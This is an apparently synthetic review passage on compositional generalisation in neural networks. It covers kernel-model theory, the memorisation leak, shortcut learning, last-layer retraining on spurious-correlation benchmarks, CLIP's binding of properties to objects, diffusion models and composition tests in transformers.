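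But the perfect code made the task very easy, because the small network only had to work out which number belonged to which factor. Most tasks require a network to use the factors, such as by adding two quantities or choosing which property matters. Lippl and Stachenfeld developed a theory of what happens in such cases.

### How a kernel model answers

A kernel model compares a new input x with every training example. Its answer is

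f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + a_N K(x, x_N),

where K is the kernel, a fixed measure of similarity, and each training example has a weight a. Training changes only these weights. An example that resembles x has a large influence on the answer, and one that doesn't has little.

A neural network becomes a kernel model if its earlier layers keep their random starting weights and only the final layer learns. The similarity K between two inputs is then the dot product of their hidden activities. Networks that are very wide, or that start with large weights, behave almost like kernel models even when every layer learns, because their internal features hardly change.

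In the theory, the input has one unit for each factor value. The nine coloured shapes need six units, and a red square switches on "red" and "square". Two objects can share zero, one or two factor values, so K has only three possible values: κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that if random layers are infinitely wide, the similarities change from layer to layer but still depend only on the number of shared factor values.

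Suppose the blue circle is not in the training set. Every training object contributes at least κ₀ times its weight to the answer. Blue objects and circles each share one value with the blue circle, so they contribute an additional κ₁ − κ₀ times their weight. Altogether,

f(blue circle) = κ₀ × (sum of all weights) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum over blue objects) + (κ₁ − κ₀) × (sum over circles).

The first term is the same for every input, the second depends only on "blue" and the third only on "circle". The model can therefore only add a value for the colour to a value for the shape. If the blue circle had been in training, that example would have contributed a further κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀ times its weight. This is the conjunction term f₁₂ from the introduction.

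The same argument applies to three factors, except that pairs can also have values. The answer for a large blue circle can include a value for "large and blue" if some training object was both. On a new combination, a kernel model therefore adds up values for the individual parts and for the partial combinations that occurred in training. The researchers call this conjunction-wise additivity.

### Why equivalence is out of reach

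This result means that, for inputs with two factors, a kernel model can generalise on adding two numbers. It can also generalise on deciding which of two items ranks higher, because it can subtract one item's rank from the other's. It can't generalise on multiplication or XOR, because no sum of separate values for the two factors gives the right answer.

The same is true of transitive equivalence, a basic form of reasoning. Of six items, A, B and C belong to one hidden group and D, E and F to another. The model sees two items at a time and must decide whether they belong to the same group. Anyone who learns that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C without having seen them together.

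Let a positive output mean "same group", and suppose that the pairs (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are missing from training. The outputs for (A, C) and (D, F) should be positive and those for (A, F) and (D, C) negative. But in a kernel model,

f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

because both sides add up the same four values, for A and D in first position and C and F in second. A positive number can't equal a negative one, so the model must get at least one of the pairs wrong. More training on other pairs doesn't help, even if they logically settle all four answers.

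The items arrive on separate units, so the input could hardly be better factored.

### Memorisation leak

Kernel models can also make errors on tasks whose answers can be written as a sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that these models underestimate the answers because part of what they learn goes into conjunction features that are useless for new combinations. The researchers call this a memorisation leak.

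The size of the leak depends on how much of the representation is devoted to each factor. With two factors, this share is

S = (κ₁ − κ₀) / (κ₂ − κ₀).

In a representation without conjunction features, S = 0.5 and each of the two factors takes up half. If S = 0.4, each factor takes up 40 per cent and conjunction features take up the remaining 20 per cent.

In one example, each of the two inputs stands for a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the correct answer is their sum. Training includes every pair that contains at least one of p selected numbers. If only zero is selected, p = 1 and training covers 17 of the 81 pairs. The model learns that (3, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 1, and is then tested on (3, 1).

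There are several ways to fit the pair (3, 0). The model can assign the value 3 to the first input, store the answer 3 for the pair as a whole, or do some of each. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which spreads the work across all useful features. The value for a number can serve p training pairs, but each pair needs a conjunction feature of its own. As a result, the two kinds of feature contribute in the ratio

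pS : (1 − 2S).

On a new pair, only the values for the individual numbers remain. The model's answer is therefore the correct sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, and the model gives 2.67 for 3 + 1. With p = 5, m is about 0.91, and the model gives 3.64. The leak disappears only if S = 0.5, but it becomes small when training covers many rows and columns of the grid. The formula assumes that the selected numbers average zero and that the full set of numbers does too. Under these conditions, it makes no difference whether the test requires interpolating between the selected numbers or extrapolating beyond them.

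Depth makes the problem worse because, in random networks, the share of complete conjunctions grows from layer to layer. For ReLU units, the researchers proved that this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers increases without limit. In that limit, the network stores each pair separately, even though its input was perfectly factored.

### A shortcut with clean inputs

This leak shrinks an answer but doesn't reverse it, so a model choosing between two classes can still choose correctly. Shortcuts are more dangerous. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive formulas for two small cases that correspond to naming a shape and ignoring its colour. With S = 0.4, a model trained on a red square and a red circle recognises a blue circle with a margin of 0.67, compared with 1 for the training examples. Adding a blue square to the training set lowers the margin for the blue circle to 0.47.

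The additional example is correct, but it makes colour look informative. The rule "red means circle, blue means square" is now right for two of the three training objects, and the model partly relies on it. The margin is still positive, so the model names the shape correctly.

With three factors, a shortcut can reverse the answer. In the researchers' context task, one factor determines which of the other two matters. The task is like sorting objects into two boxes, with an instruction to sort by either colour or shape. Three of the six colours belong in box 1 and the other three in box 2, and the six shapes are split the same way. The colours, shapes and two instructions make 72 combinations. The held-out objects have a colour that belongs in box 2 and a shape that belongs in box 1.

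| Box for the colour | Box for the shape | Correct when sorting by colour | Correct when sorting by shape | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

Each row covers nine objects, each paired with both instructions, so the three training rows contain 54 combinations. A rule based only on the instruction, with box 1 for "by colour" and box 2 for "by shape", is right for 9 of the 18 combinations in the first row, 9 in the second and all 18 in the third. That makes 36 out of 54, or two thirds. The same rule is wrong for every held-out combination in the last row.

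The shortcut becomes much weaker if training leaves out only a two-by-two block of colours and shapes from the last row, instead of the full three-by-three block. Five of the nine objects then return to training under both instructions, which adds ten counterexamples. The instruction now predicts 36 of 64 answers (9/16), which is little better than guessing.

A kernel model can represent the correct rule in both cases, because every instruction occurs in training with every colour and every shape. It can add a value for the instruction and colour to a value for the instruction and shape, setting the irrelevant value to zero. But whether training finds this solution depends on the representation. In calculations for many different representations, each model got either all or none of the held-out combinations right, because every held-out combination has the same relationship to the training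 set.

When the three-by-three block was left out, models succeeded only if pairs of factors had a large share of the representation relative to single factors. Most representations worked when the two-by-two block was left out. The models that failed gave large weights to the instruction alone and to complete combinations. They had learned the shortcut and memorised the exceptions, like a network that keeps a colour code and stores one red circle separately.

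Coverage was high in both cases, at 75 per cent of all combinations with the larger block missing and 89 per cent with the smaller one missing. The two cases differed in how well the instruction predicted the answer. Changing the number of layers or the type of unit could also turn complete success into complete failure. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity explains why studies of disentangled codes have disagreed so much.

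### Tests on trained networks

To test whether the theory applies beyond kernel models, the researchers trained all layers of convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). Each factor had its own picture, and each factor value corresponded to one category of picture. The factors were therefore still separate, but the networks had to recognise their values from the pictures. The convolutional networks received handwritten digits, so any picture of a 7 might stand for the number −2. The ResNets and vision transformers received small photographs of animals and vehicles.

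When the networks added hidden numbers, their answers for new pairs were too small by a roughly constant proportion, as the theory predicts. The answers improved when training included more of the grid and when the pictures were further apart. Convolutional networks process small neighbourhoods of an image, so pictures that are close together produce more conjunction features. Distance had a slight effect in vision transformers.

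On the context task, all three types scored above chance when the smaller blocks were left out, but below chance when the three-by-three block was left out, as expected from the shortcut. The convolutional networks' answers were also close to conjunction-wise sums, with an R² above 0.95 in most conditions, although their design did not require this.

However, the exact formula did not hold. In the convolutional networks, S changed considerably during training, whereas the theory assumes it stays fixed. Networks that started with a higher S generally gave better answers, but the improvement did not match the predicted amount.

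ReLU networks with clean inputs departed further from the theory. For training pairs that contain −4 or 4, the formula gives m = 2S, which is less than 1 for any representation with conjunction features, but the networks got every held-out sum right. When the training pairs contained −2 or 2 instead, the networks were correct for numbers between −2 and 2 but not for numbers outside that range. According to the theory, it shouldn't matter whether the numbers are inside or outside the range.

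The theory was also less accurate for codes learned from images. The codes of 1,800 disentangling networks from the 2019 study by Locatello and colleagues were only partly factored. Averaged over many random tasks, the networks' answers were still close to sums, and the networks did not generalise on transitive equivalence. But S did not predict how well the networks added numbers.

Some of the predictions extend to language models. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* applied the kernel approach to rankings with exceptions and tested it on Llama and Qwen models with one to four billion weights. The training task was to predict winners among sports teams or poker hands. Most of the results followed a single ranking, but a few in the middle formed a loop, such as C beating D, D beating E and E beating C.

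According to the theory, learning the loop distorts the ranks on either side of it, so a team just above the loop can end up ranked lower than a team just below the loop. The language models did well on new pairs from the same side of the loop. Their results on pairs from opposite sides varied widely, and some models were wrong more often than right. Stronger penalties for moving away from the original weights made these errors more systematic, as the theory predicted.

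### Drawing a bump at a new position

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that receive a horizontal position x and a vertical position y as separate inputs and draw a blurred spot, or bump, at that point of a 28-by-28 image. Training leaves out all bumps in a square region at the centre or in a corner. Every value of x and every value of y still occurs in training, but the combinations inside that region do not.

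The researchers tried several ways of encoding the two positions. Some used a single number for each position, and others used a group of units, which *Vector-based Representation is the Key* had suggested might be what matters. None worked. Bumps near the edge of the missing region sometimes came out partly right. Further inside, the networks drew several bumps, some at the correct x and others at the correct y, but all in places where they had seen bumps during training.

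The output for a new position was approximately the sum of two outputs, one for the given x with an average y and one for the given y with an average x. In effect, the network overlaid training images that shared one coordinate with the new position.

The kernel theory helps to explain this. In a correct image, the brightness of the pixel in column u and row v is

e^(−(u − x)²/2σ²) × e^(−(v − y)²/2σ²),

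where σ is the width of the bump. The pixel is bright only if its column matches x *and* its row matches y. This is a product, and a conjunction-wise sum can't produce it for a new pair. The best it can do is to add a pattern for x to a pattern for y, which is roughly what the networks drew. The theory doesn't strictly apply, because all layers of these networks learned and most of the encodings made neighbouring positions similar. But the failure looks the same.

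Superposition also occurs when no new combination is involved. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees.

### How the factors get mixed again

To see what happened to the factors inside the bump-drawing networks, the group measured how each layer responded to small changes in position. Changing x slightly moves the layer's activity in one direction, and changing y moves it in another. If g_xx and g_yy are the squared lengths of these two movements and g_xy is their inner product, the factorisation score is

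1 − |g_xy| / (g_xx + g_yy).

It equals 1 if the two directions are at right angles, and falls to 0.5 if they are the same and equally long.

The score and the accuracy of a linear readout of x and y both started high and fell from layer to layer. The layers also stretched and compressed the missing region unevenly. Liang and colleagues conclude that the network re-entangles the factors as it expands a few inputs into hundreds of pixels.

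The task doesn't require this loss. Away from the edges of the image, a correctly drawn bump would score 1, because moving it sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in orthogonal ways. But the measurements show only that mixing accompanies the failure. The score declined gradually in most of the networks, and it isn't clear how much mixing is enough to cause errors.

### Two remedies

The group found two ways to make the networks draw bumps in the missing region. One changes the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y has its own table of weights with the same dimensions as the image. The network then represents each coordinate in the space where it will draw. This alone was not enough, so the researchers also added two penalties, one that favours tables made up of few simple patterns and one that discourages variation along their rows and columns.

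With both penalties, the tables developed vertical or horizontal bands that marked a column or a row, and the network could draw bumps in the missing region even when that region was in a corner. Without either penalty, the network had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on new ones. The penalty on the number of patterns helped only slightly by itself. The penalty on variation helped much more but increased the error on training positions. Using both kept the error low on training and new positions.

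The other remedy is to add training images that show one coordinate at a time, as a vertical stripe for each x and a horizontal stripe for each y. A network trained only on stripes responded to a new pair of coordinates by drawing two crossing stripes. When training also included a modest number of bumps, all outside the missing region, the network learned to keep only the intersection. Units in its early layers responded to stripes, and units in later layers to bumps.

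This also reduced the data required. For images of N by N pixels, the number of images a network needed to place 90 per cent of bumps correctly grew roughly as N³ with bumps alone. With stripes, it was about 9N (2N stripes and 7N bumps). Doubling the width of the image therefore requires about eight times as many examples without stripes, but only twice as many with them.

Stripes split a difficult problem into two easier ones. The first is to draw a stripe for each coordinate and add them together, and even a kernel model can extend this sum to new pairs of coordinates. The second is to keep only the intersection of the stripes. This operation is the same everywhere in the image, so the network can learn it in one place and use it in another.

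Both remedies rely on knowing the factors and what each one looks like in the output. This is straightforward for horizontal and vertical position, but it is less obvious what image would show a shape without a size, or a facial expression without a face. Liang and colleagues describe their setting as a toy problem and don't claim that the methods work universally.

### What feature learning changes

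The strict limits of the kernel theory come from fixed features. Networks that start with small weights change their internal features much more during training, which removes some of these limits. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same kind of ReLU network on transitive equivalence with large and with small starting weights. The network behaved like a kernel model and failed on new pairs when the starting weights were large, but generalised correctly when they were small.

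This happens because feature learning favours solutions with few active features and small weights overall. Using one unit for several matching pairs takes fewer features and less total weight than using a separate unit for each. A unit that learns to respond to both (A, B) and (B, C) has similar weights for A, B and C, so it also responds to (A, C). In the trained networks, each unit did have identical weights for equivalent items.

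A convolutional network also made progress on an equivalence task with pictures of digits, but only when the two digits were far enough apart. When they were in the same place, it did not generalise at all. So the benefit of feature learning seems to depend on how easily the network can keep the two inputs separate.

Other work points to similar limits of fixed features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on learning theory, concludes that the kernel regime is inadequate for tasks built up in several levels, and that depth helps with these only if the features adapt to the data. In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) gave recurrent networks the task of inferring one of several hidden variables from a series of observations whose probabilities depended on all of them at once.

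Networks with fixed random connections and a trained readout did exactly as well as a calculation that treats the variables as independent. Fully trained networks matched the best possible calculation, which accounts for interactions between the variables. With only one hidden variable, and so no interaction, the difference disappeared. This experiment tested how networks use interactions rather than whether they handle new combinations. In a later experiment, Schwarcz had networks learn the interactions themselves. The networks could then handle new combinations of variables, but only if training involved enough variables.

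But feature learning doesn't remove shortcuts. On the context task, ReLU networks with small starting weights still relied on the instruction when training left out the three-by-three block, and they failed on the held-out combinations. In the XOR theorem, too, a network that trains all its layers follows a shortcut even though it receives every factor as a separate number.

Factored inputs are therefore not sufficient for compositional generalisation. They make it likely only when the training data offer no strong shortcut and the later layers can learn how the factors combine. A sum is easy to learn, but a product or a test of equivalence requires features that fixed random layers don't provide. This is consistent with the theorem that stable linear readouts need a linearly factored code, because the theorem gives a necessary condition, not a sufficient one.

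For kernel models, we can predict which new combinations will succeed from the training set and the similarities. No comparable theory exists yet for networks that learn their features, and *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* lists developing one as future work. Such a theory would have to explain, for example, why ReLU networks produced perfect sums after training on pairs with −4 or 4.

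## Whether the compositional feature is missing or only unused

When a network trained on red squares, blue circles and green triangles labels a red circle a square, we can't tell why from the answer alone. The network may never have learned to detect shape. It may represent shape but give it too little weight in the answer. Or, in a picture with several objects, it may detect every colour and shape but attach the colours to the wrong objects.

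One way to tell these cases apart is to replace only the last layer, which is a linear readout of the features below it. If the network doesn't represent shape, new weights should help little, because they can't create a shape detector. If it represents shape but doesn't use it, new weights should correct the answers. If it attaches colours to the wrong objects, new weights can help only if the layers below still encode which colour belongs to which object.

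### Which features survive training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used pictures that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained two standard image networks to name one of these properties, then froze the weights. To see what the upper layers still contained, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, to recover each property from the layers' activity.

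They also probed networks with random weights. In one of these, a probe decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer, and decoded shape and texture well above chance. A feature can therefore be decodable before the network has learned anything. Training made the property the network had to name easier to decode and the other properties harder, though they stayed above chance.

When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour became almost perfectly decodable. Shape was much less decodable than colour, and in some layers it was less decodable than before training. Gradient starvation can explain why the decodability of shape did not improve, but not why it fell. Learning colour apparently changed weights that the representation of shape had depended on.

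In another experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained an easy feature that a weighted sum can compute, and the other half contained a hard feature that required XOR. The hard feature predicted 90 per cent of the labels, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when the easy feature predicted only 80 per cent. Probes could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still recover single input numbers with about 80 per cent accuracy, even from a half that was useless for the task. The network had therefore kept information about the individual numbers but not the combination of them that the hard feature required, so the hard feature was missing rather than unused.

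### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures show a bird on the wrong kind of background. After ordinary training, a network averaged 98.1 per cent accuracy, but 74.9 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

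The researchers then replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell to 94.2 per cent. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. A leading method that trains the whole network with group labels reached 91.4 per cent on the birds and 88.9 per cent on the faces.

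The group also ran a test that needed no retraining. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then showed them the test birds on a plain grey background.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, natural backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

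With the background removed, even the network trained without any mismatched birds classified images almost as accurately as the others. Its original last layer must therefore have used the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for each class was close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. This suggests that the network misclassified mismatched birds mainly because the background score outweighed the bird score.

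However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have had good bird detectors before they saw Waterbirds. The group therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves, like the digits above photographs that Shah and colleagues used. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top half always predicted the label in training, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new linear classifier trained on the frozen features could still accurately identify digits or clothing in the bottom half, but not vehicles. When the top half did not match the label in 1 per cent of the training pictures, the classifier could identify the vehicles too.

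These results are compatible with those of Hermann and Lampinen. The core feature seems most likely to be missing when it is hard to compute and the shortcut leaves few errors to learn from. The XOR model also gives reason not to assume that the core feature is present, although neurons for XOR eventually develop alongside those for the shortcut if the share of minority examples stays constant. LaBonte and Muthukumar call it a "tenuous" assumption that networks learn both features and merely weight them badly in the last layer.

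The method also had limited success with texture. When shape and texture conflict, image networks trained on ImageNet mostly classify by texture, and one network classified by shape in only 21.4 per cent of cases. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4 per cent. Most of the increase to 81.4 per cent therefore required different features, or at least a different balance between them in earlier layers.

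### What the retraining data contribute

Some studies had reported that retraining the last layer helps even if the new data are as unbalanced as the original training data. If so, retraining itself would tend to favour core features. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on four image and text benchmarks. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining.

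Retraining gave clear improvements only when its data were more balanced than the original data. With less balanced data, it lowered the worst group's accuracy. The results were often close to those from training a whole network on data with the same balance as the retraining set. This suggests that the networks had learned useful core features from unbalanced data, and that the balanced examples then provided information about which features to rely on. All the networks were pretrained, though, so the experiment can't show where the features came from.

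Failed retraining doesn't prove that a feature is missing either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used very little data. In one task, a network had to decide whether a small square was dark or bright, and the brightness of the background predicted the answer in 98 per cent of the pictures. The 800 training pictures included only 8 from each of the two minority groups. The network's accuracy averaged 51.1 per cent over the four groups.

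Retraining the last layer on 32 balanced pictures from the training set raised this only to 52.1 per cent. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which also changed only the last layer, reached 94.5 per cent. This method generates altered pictures that make the network change its answer. An unbiased classifier, in place of a human expert, then picks out the pictures whose correct answer has stayed the same, and the method adds these to the training set with their original labels.

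The frozen layers must have encoded the brightness of the square well enough for such a high score. Retraining on the 32 pictures probably didn't reveal this because the network already classified all of them correctly, which left little error for the last layer to learn from. Delzer and Bender warn that reusing training pictures probably made retraining less effective.

### Where the shortcut sits

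Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, examined how much each part of a network contributes to the damage shortcuts cause. Their three datasets were Waterbirds, photographs of faces, and small pictures with a digit as a watermark. Each had a clean version, where the shortcut carried no information about the label, and a skewed version, where it nearly always matched the label. They divided four types of network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean pictures and the others on skewed ones.

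The table shows the error of one of the networks, a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds, on clean test pictures. The two middle values are calculated from the study's reported shares of the damage.

| Training data for the layers below | Training data for the last layer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.1% |
| Clean | Skewed | about 2.2% |
| Skewed | Clean | about 7.4% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 18.2% |

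Training the last layer on skewed pictures did almost no harm if the earlier layers had learned from clean ones. Training only the earlier layers on skewed pictures did some harm, but most of the damage appeared only when both parts had learned from them. It seems the earlier layers make the shortcut prominent and the last layer then relies on it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly lose the core feature. But the layers that encoded the shortcut varied. The watermark's effect arose mainly in the second and third blocks of a vision transformer, while the effect of gender in the face pictures arose mainly in the fifth block of every network.

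Most of the "forgetting" in networks fine-tuned on strongly skewed data could equally be called disuse. Between 66.9 and 87.9 per cent of the additional error disappeared when the last layer alone learned from clean pictures, so the layers below must still have contained much of the core feature. The remaining 12 to 33 per cent is closer to a real loss of information, and it came mostly from the block just before the last layer.

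Using features from earlier layers may avoid that loss. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important properties towards the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

A shortcut that shares neurons with the core feature is also harder to remove. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), last-layer retraining relies on the assumption that ordinary training learns features well and independently of each other. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found that shortcut features were only partly separate from other features, and that the degree of separation depended on the type of network.

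### Which colour belongs to which object

CLIP matches pictures with captions by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, found that it often treats a caption as an unordered collection of words. Their benchmark pairs each real photograph with a correct caption and one that swaps the properties or roles of two objects. CLIP chose the correct caption about 63 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent.

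Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, investigated where this binding of properties to objects fails, using three collections of computer-rendered scenes with two objects each. CLIP chose correctly between a caption like "red cube and blue sphere" and the same caption with the colours swapped in 50 to 56 per cent of cases, close to guessing. But linear probes recovered the colour or other property of a given object with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy from the codes for pictures, and at least 99 per cent from the codes for captions.

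Random guessing among eight colours would score about 12 per cent, but this is too low a standard because a probe that knows only which two colours are in the scene, and not which object has which, can be right half the time. The group therefore trained encoders to recognise the properties without linking them to objects. In one of the collections, probes on these encoders scored 66 per cent for pictures and 85 per cent for captions, compared with 96 and 100 per cent for CLIP. The gap for pictures is good evidence that CLIP's picture codes record which properties belong to which object. The evidence from captions is weaker because the control score was so high.

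Crowded scenes gave similar results. In pictures of green spheres and red cubes, a linear classifier detected with over 80 per cent accuracy whether a single red sphere was also present, in scenes of up to 35 objects. A list of the colours and shapes present would not be enough for this, because every picture already contains red objects and spheres. Matching the same pictures with captions was no more accurate than chance.

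Koishigarina and colleagues then left both encoders frozen and trained a matrix A that transforms the caption codes before the comparison. The similarity score becomes

(picture code) · A(caption code).

The training data included captions with swapped properties. Accuracy on new examples rose from 58 to 95 per cent in one collection and from 50 to 94 per cent in another. This method is the counterpart of retraining the last layer, and its success suggests that each encoder represents binding, but in a form that the comparison can't match. The proposed explanation is that CLIP's training didn't require the two forms to be aligned, because picking the right caption for a picture from among unrelated ones rarely depends on which object has which colour.

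The improvement was less consistent on real photographs. On the benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, accuracy rose from 63 to 82 per cent for exchanged roles, but only from 63 to 69 per cent for exchanged properties. Retraining both encoders gave 81 per cent for roles and 71 per cent for properties, so the small gain for properties can't be due only to the simplicity of the matrix.

### New combinations that plain prompts miss

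Image generators have no last layer that classifies shapes, but researchers can ask whether a generator can draw a combination that its prompts don't yet produce. Okawa and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on simple shapes. The models first memorised the training data, then learned to draw combinations increasingly different from it. Success on a new combination appeared suddenly because it requires every factor to be right. If a model gets each of three factors right half the time, independently of the others, it draws the whole combination correctly 12.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per factor, the figure is 73 per cent.

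Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained a diffusion model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted it for small blue ones. At first, it drew something closer to one of the combinations it had trained on. Which combination depended on whether colour or size changed the pixels more.

The researchers then tested versions of the model saved during training and asked each for the new combination in three ways. The first was the plain prompt. The second added or subtracted the components for particular properties, such as blue, in the model's internal activity. The third exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In all five training runs, the second and third methods began to work after about 6,000 steps. The plain prompt worked only after about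 8,000 steps, and in some runs it never did.

Adding "blue" from outside failed before about 6,000 steps, so the model must have learned something by then that made the intervention work, and the intervention does not do all the composing itself. Park and colleagues also inserted the prompt-processing part of a fully trained model into earlier versions of the model. When the final model responded to plain prompts, this transplant worked from about the same point in training as the special methods. In the late phase of training, the model therefore seems mainly to learn to connect the prompt to an ability that the rest of the model already has.

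A model trained on photographs of faces, but none of women in hats, did not learn to generate women in hats from plain prompts within two million training steps. Interventions on its internal activity could produce these images, and their accuracy rose at about 500,000 steps.

Incomplete captions can cause the same problem. The group trained a model on red triangles and on circles of both colours, but removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles. In three of five runs, the plain prompt for a blue triangle still failed after 2,000 steps, while exaggerating the colour gave perfect results after about 1,000. When the group removed the word from all of these prompts, the model drew red triangles even for prompts that specified blue.

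### From decodable to used

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about shape, but the probe itself may be grouping the objects by shape. Suppose a layer has only conjunction features, with one unit for each of the nine coloured shapes. A linear probe trained on all nine can classify shape perfectly by mapping the three circle units to "circle", and likewise for the other shapes. A probe trained without the blue circle can't identify its shape, because nothing in the training data links that unit to "circle".

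This weakness affects several of the results above. Waterbirds has only four combinations of bird and background, and the balanced retraining set contains all of them. High accuracy after retraining shows that the features are good enough to learn all four cases, not that a rule learned from some would extend to the others. The same problem may explain a result from Uselis and colleagues' experiments with intermediate coverage, where probes trained on all combinations could decode both factors but the networks still misclassified many new combinations.

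Koishigarina and colleagues partly avoided the problem by keeping the pairings in the test scenes out of the probes' training data. But a probe that names the colour of cubes has to be trained on cubes of every colour, so a new scene can only pair a red cube, already in the training data, with a different object. They therefore describe their test as one of binding, not compositional generalisation.

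A stricter test would withhold some combinations from the new last layer as well. In the nine-object example, researchers could train a network from scratch on the diagonal, freeze all but its last layer, and retrain that layer on the diagonal plus red circles, blue triangles and green squares. They would then test it on the three remaining combinations, and repeat the retraining and testing with the network's random starting weights frozen instead. If the trained network did much better than the untrained one, training must have produced a representation of shape that carries over between colours. If it did no better, shape was probably missing, provided that the new layer had enough fresh pictures.

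Even this would not show whether the original network used shape, because the new last layer might use something that the old one did not. To find out, researchers would have to change the internal code and leave all later layers as they were. They could take a picture of a red square, replace the part of its code that represents shape with the corresponding part from a red circle, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the network uses shape. If the answer stays the same even though probes can decode shape, the feature is present but unused. The experiments on diffusion models come closest to this, because researchers alter the internal activity and then judge the picture that the rest of the model produces. To test composition, researchers should also identify the shape part using only red objects and then swap it between blue ones. If they used all the combinations to find it,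 the swap would have the same weakness as the probe.

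## Whether success on unseen combinations shows composition in language models

Few researchers can alter the internals of the largest language models, so most claims about composition in these models are based on the models' answers. Willkomm and colleagues warn that a model can get such answers right by fitting new symbols into a familiar structure. A simpler problem is that a test combination can look new but require something the model has already learned to do.

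### New in wording, equal in effect

For example, three operations can be applied to a word in sequence. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, filter keeps only the vowels, and mode returns the most frequent letter. Each position in the sequence is a factor, and the operation in that position is its value. The table shows the results of all six orders for two words.

| Order of operations | "banana" | "pepper" |
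|---|---|---|
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| mode, filter, sort | a | nothing |
| mode, sort, filter | a | nothing |
| sort, mode, filter | a | nothing |

Sort doesn't affect the result, so only the order of filter and mode matters. The six sequences therefore compute only two functions, and both give the same answer for words like "banana", whose most frequent letter is a vowel. Suppose a model is trained on the first sequence and tested on the third. The wording is new, but a model that has learned "return the most frequent vowel" as a single operation can answer correctly without knowing what filter does.

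In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set. They argue that a test sequence should count as unseen only if no training sequence computes the same function.

### Direct and step-by-step models

Researchers trained small transformers to apply two to six different operations in sequence to strings of six letters. Some models learned to give only the final string (direct models), while others learned to write out the string after every operation (step-by-step models).

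One benchmark used six random one-to-one functions, each replacing every letter with another according to a fixed table. The researchers compared the outputs of all sequences of these functions on 1,000 strings and found no two sequences that computed the same function. The other benchmark used six string functions: sort, filter, mode, shift (moves each letter one place along the alphabet), concatenate (joins two strings) and union (joins two strings and drops repeated letters). Many sequences of these functions are fully or partly equivalent.

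With the random functions, direct models applied the training sequences to new strings with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. On held-out sequences they scored zero at every length, although training covered 80 per cent of the sequences. An answer counted only if every letter was right, so models that scored zero could still have got some letters right. Step-by-step models were almost perfect on the same held-out sequences. Models with 12 layers instead of three showed the same contrast.

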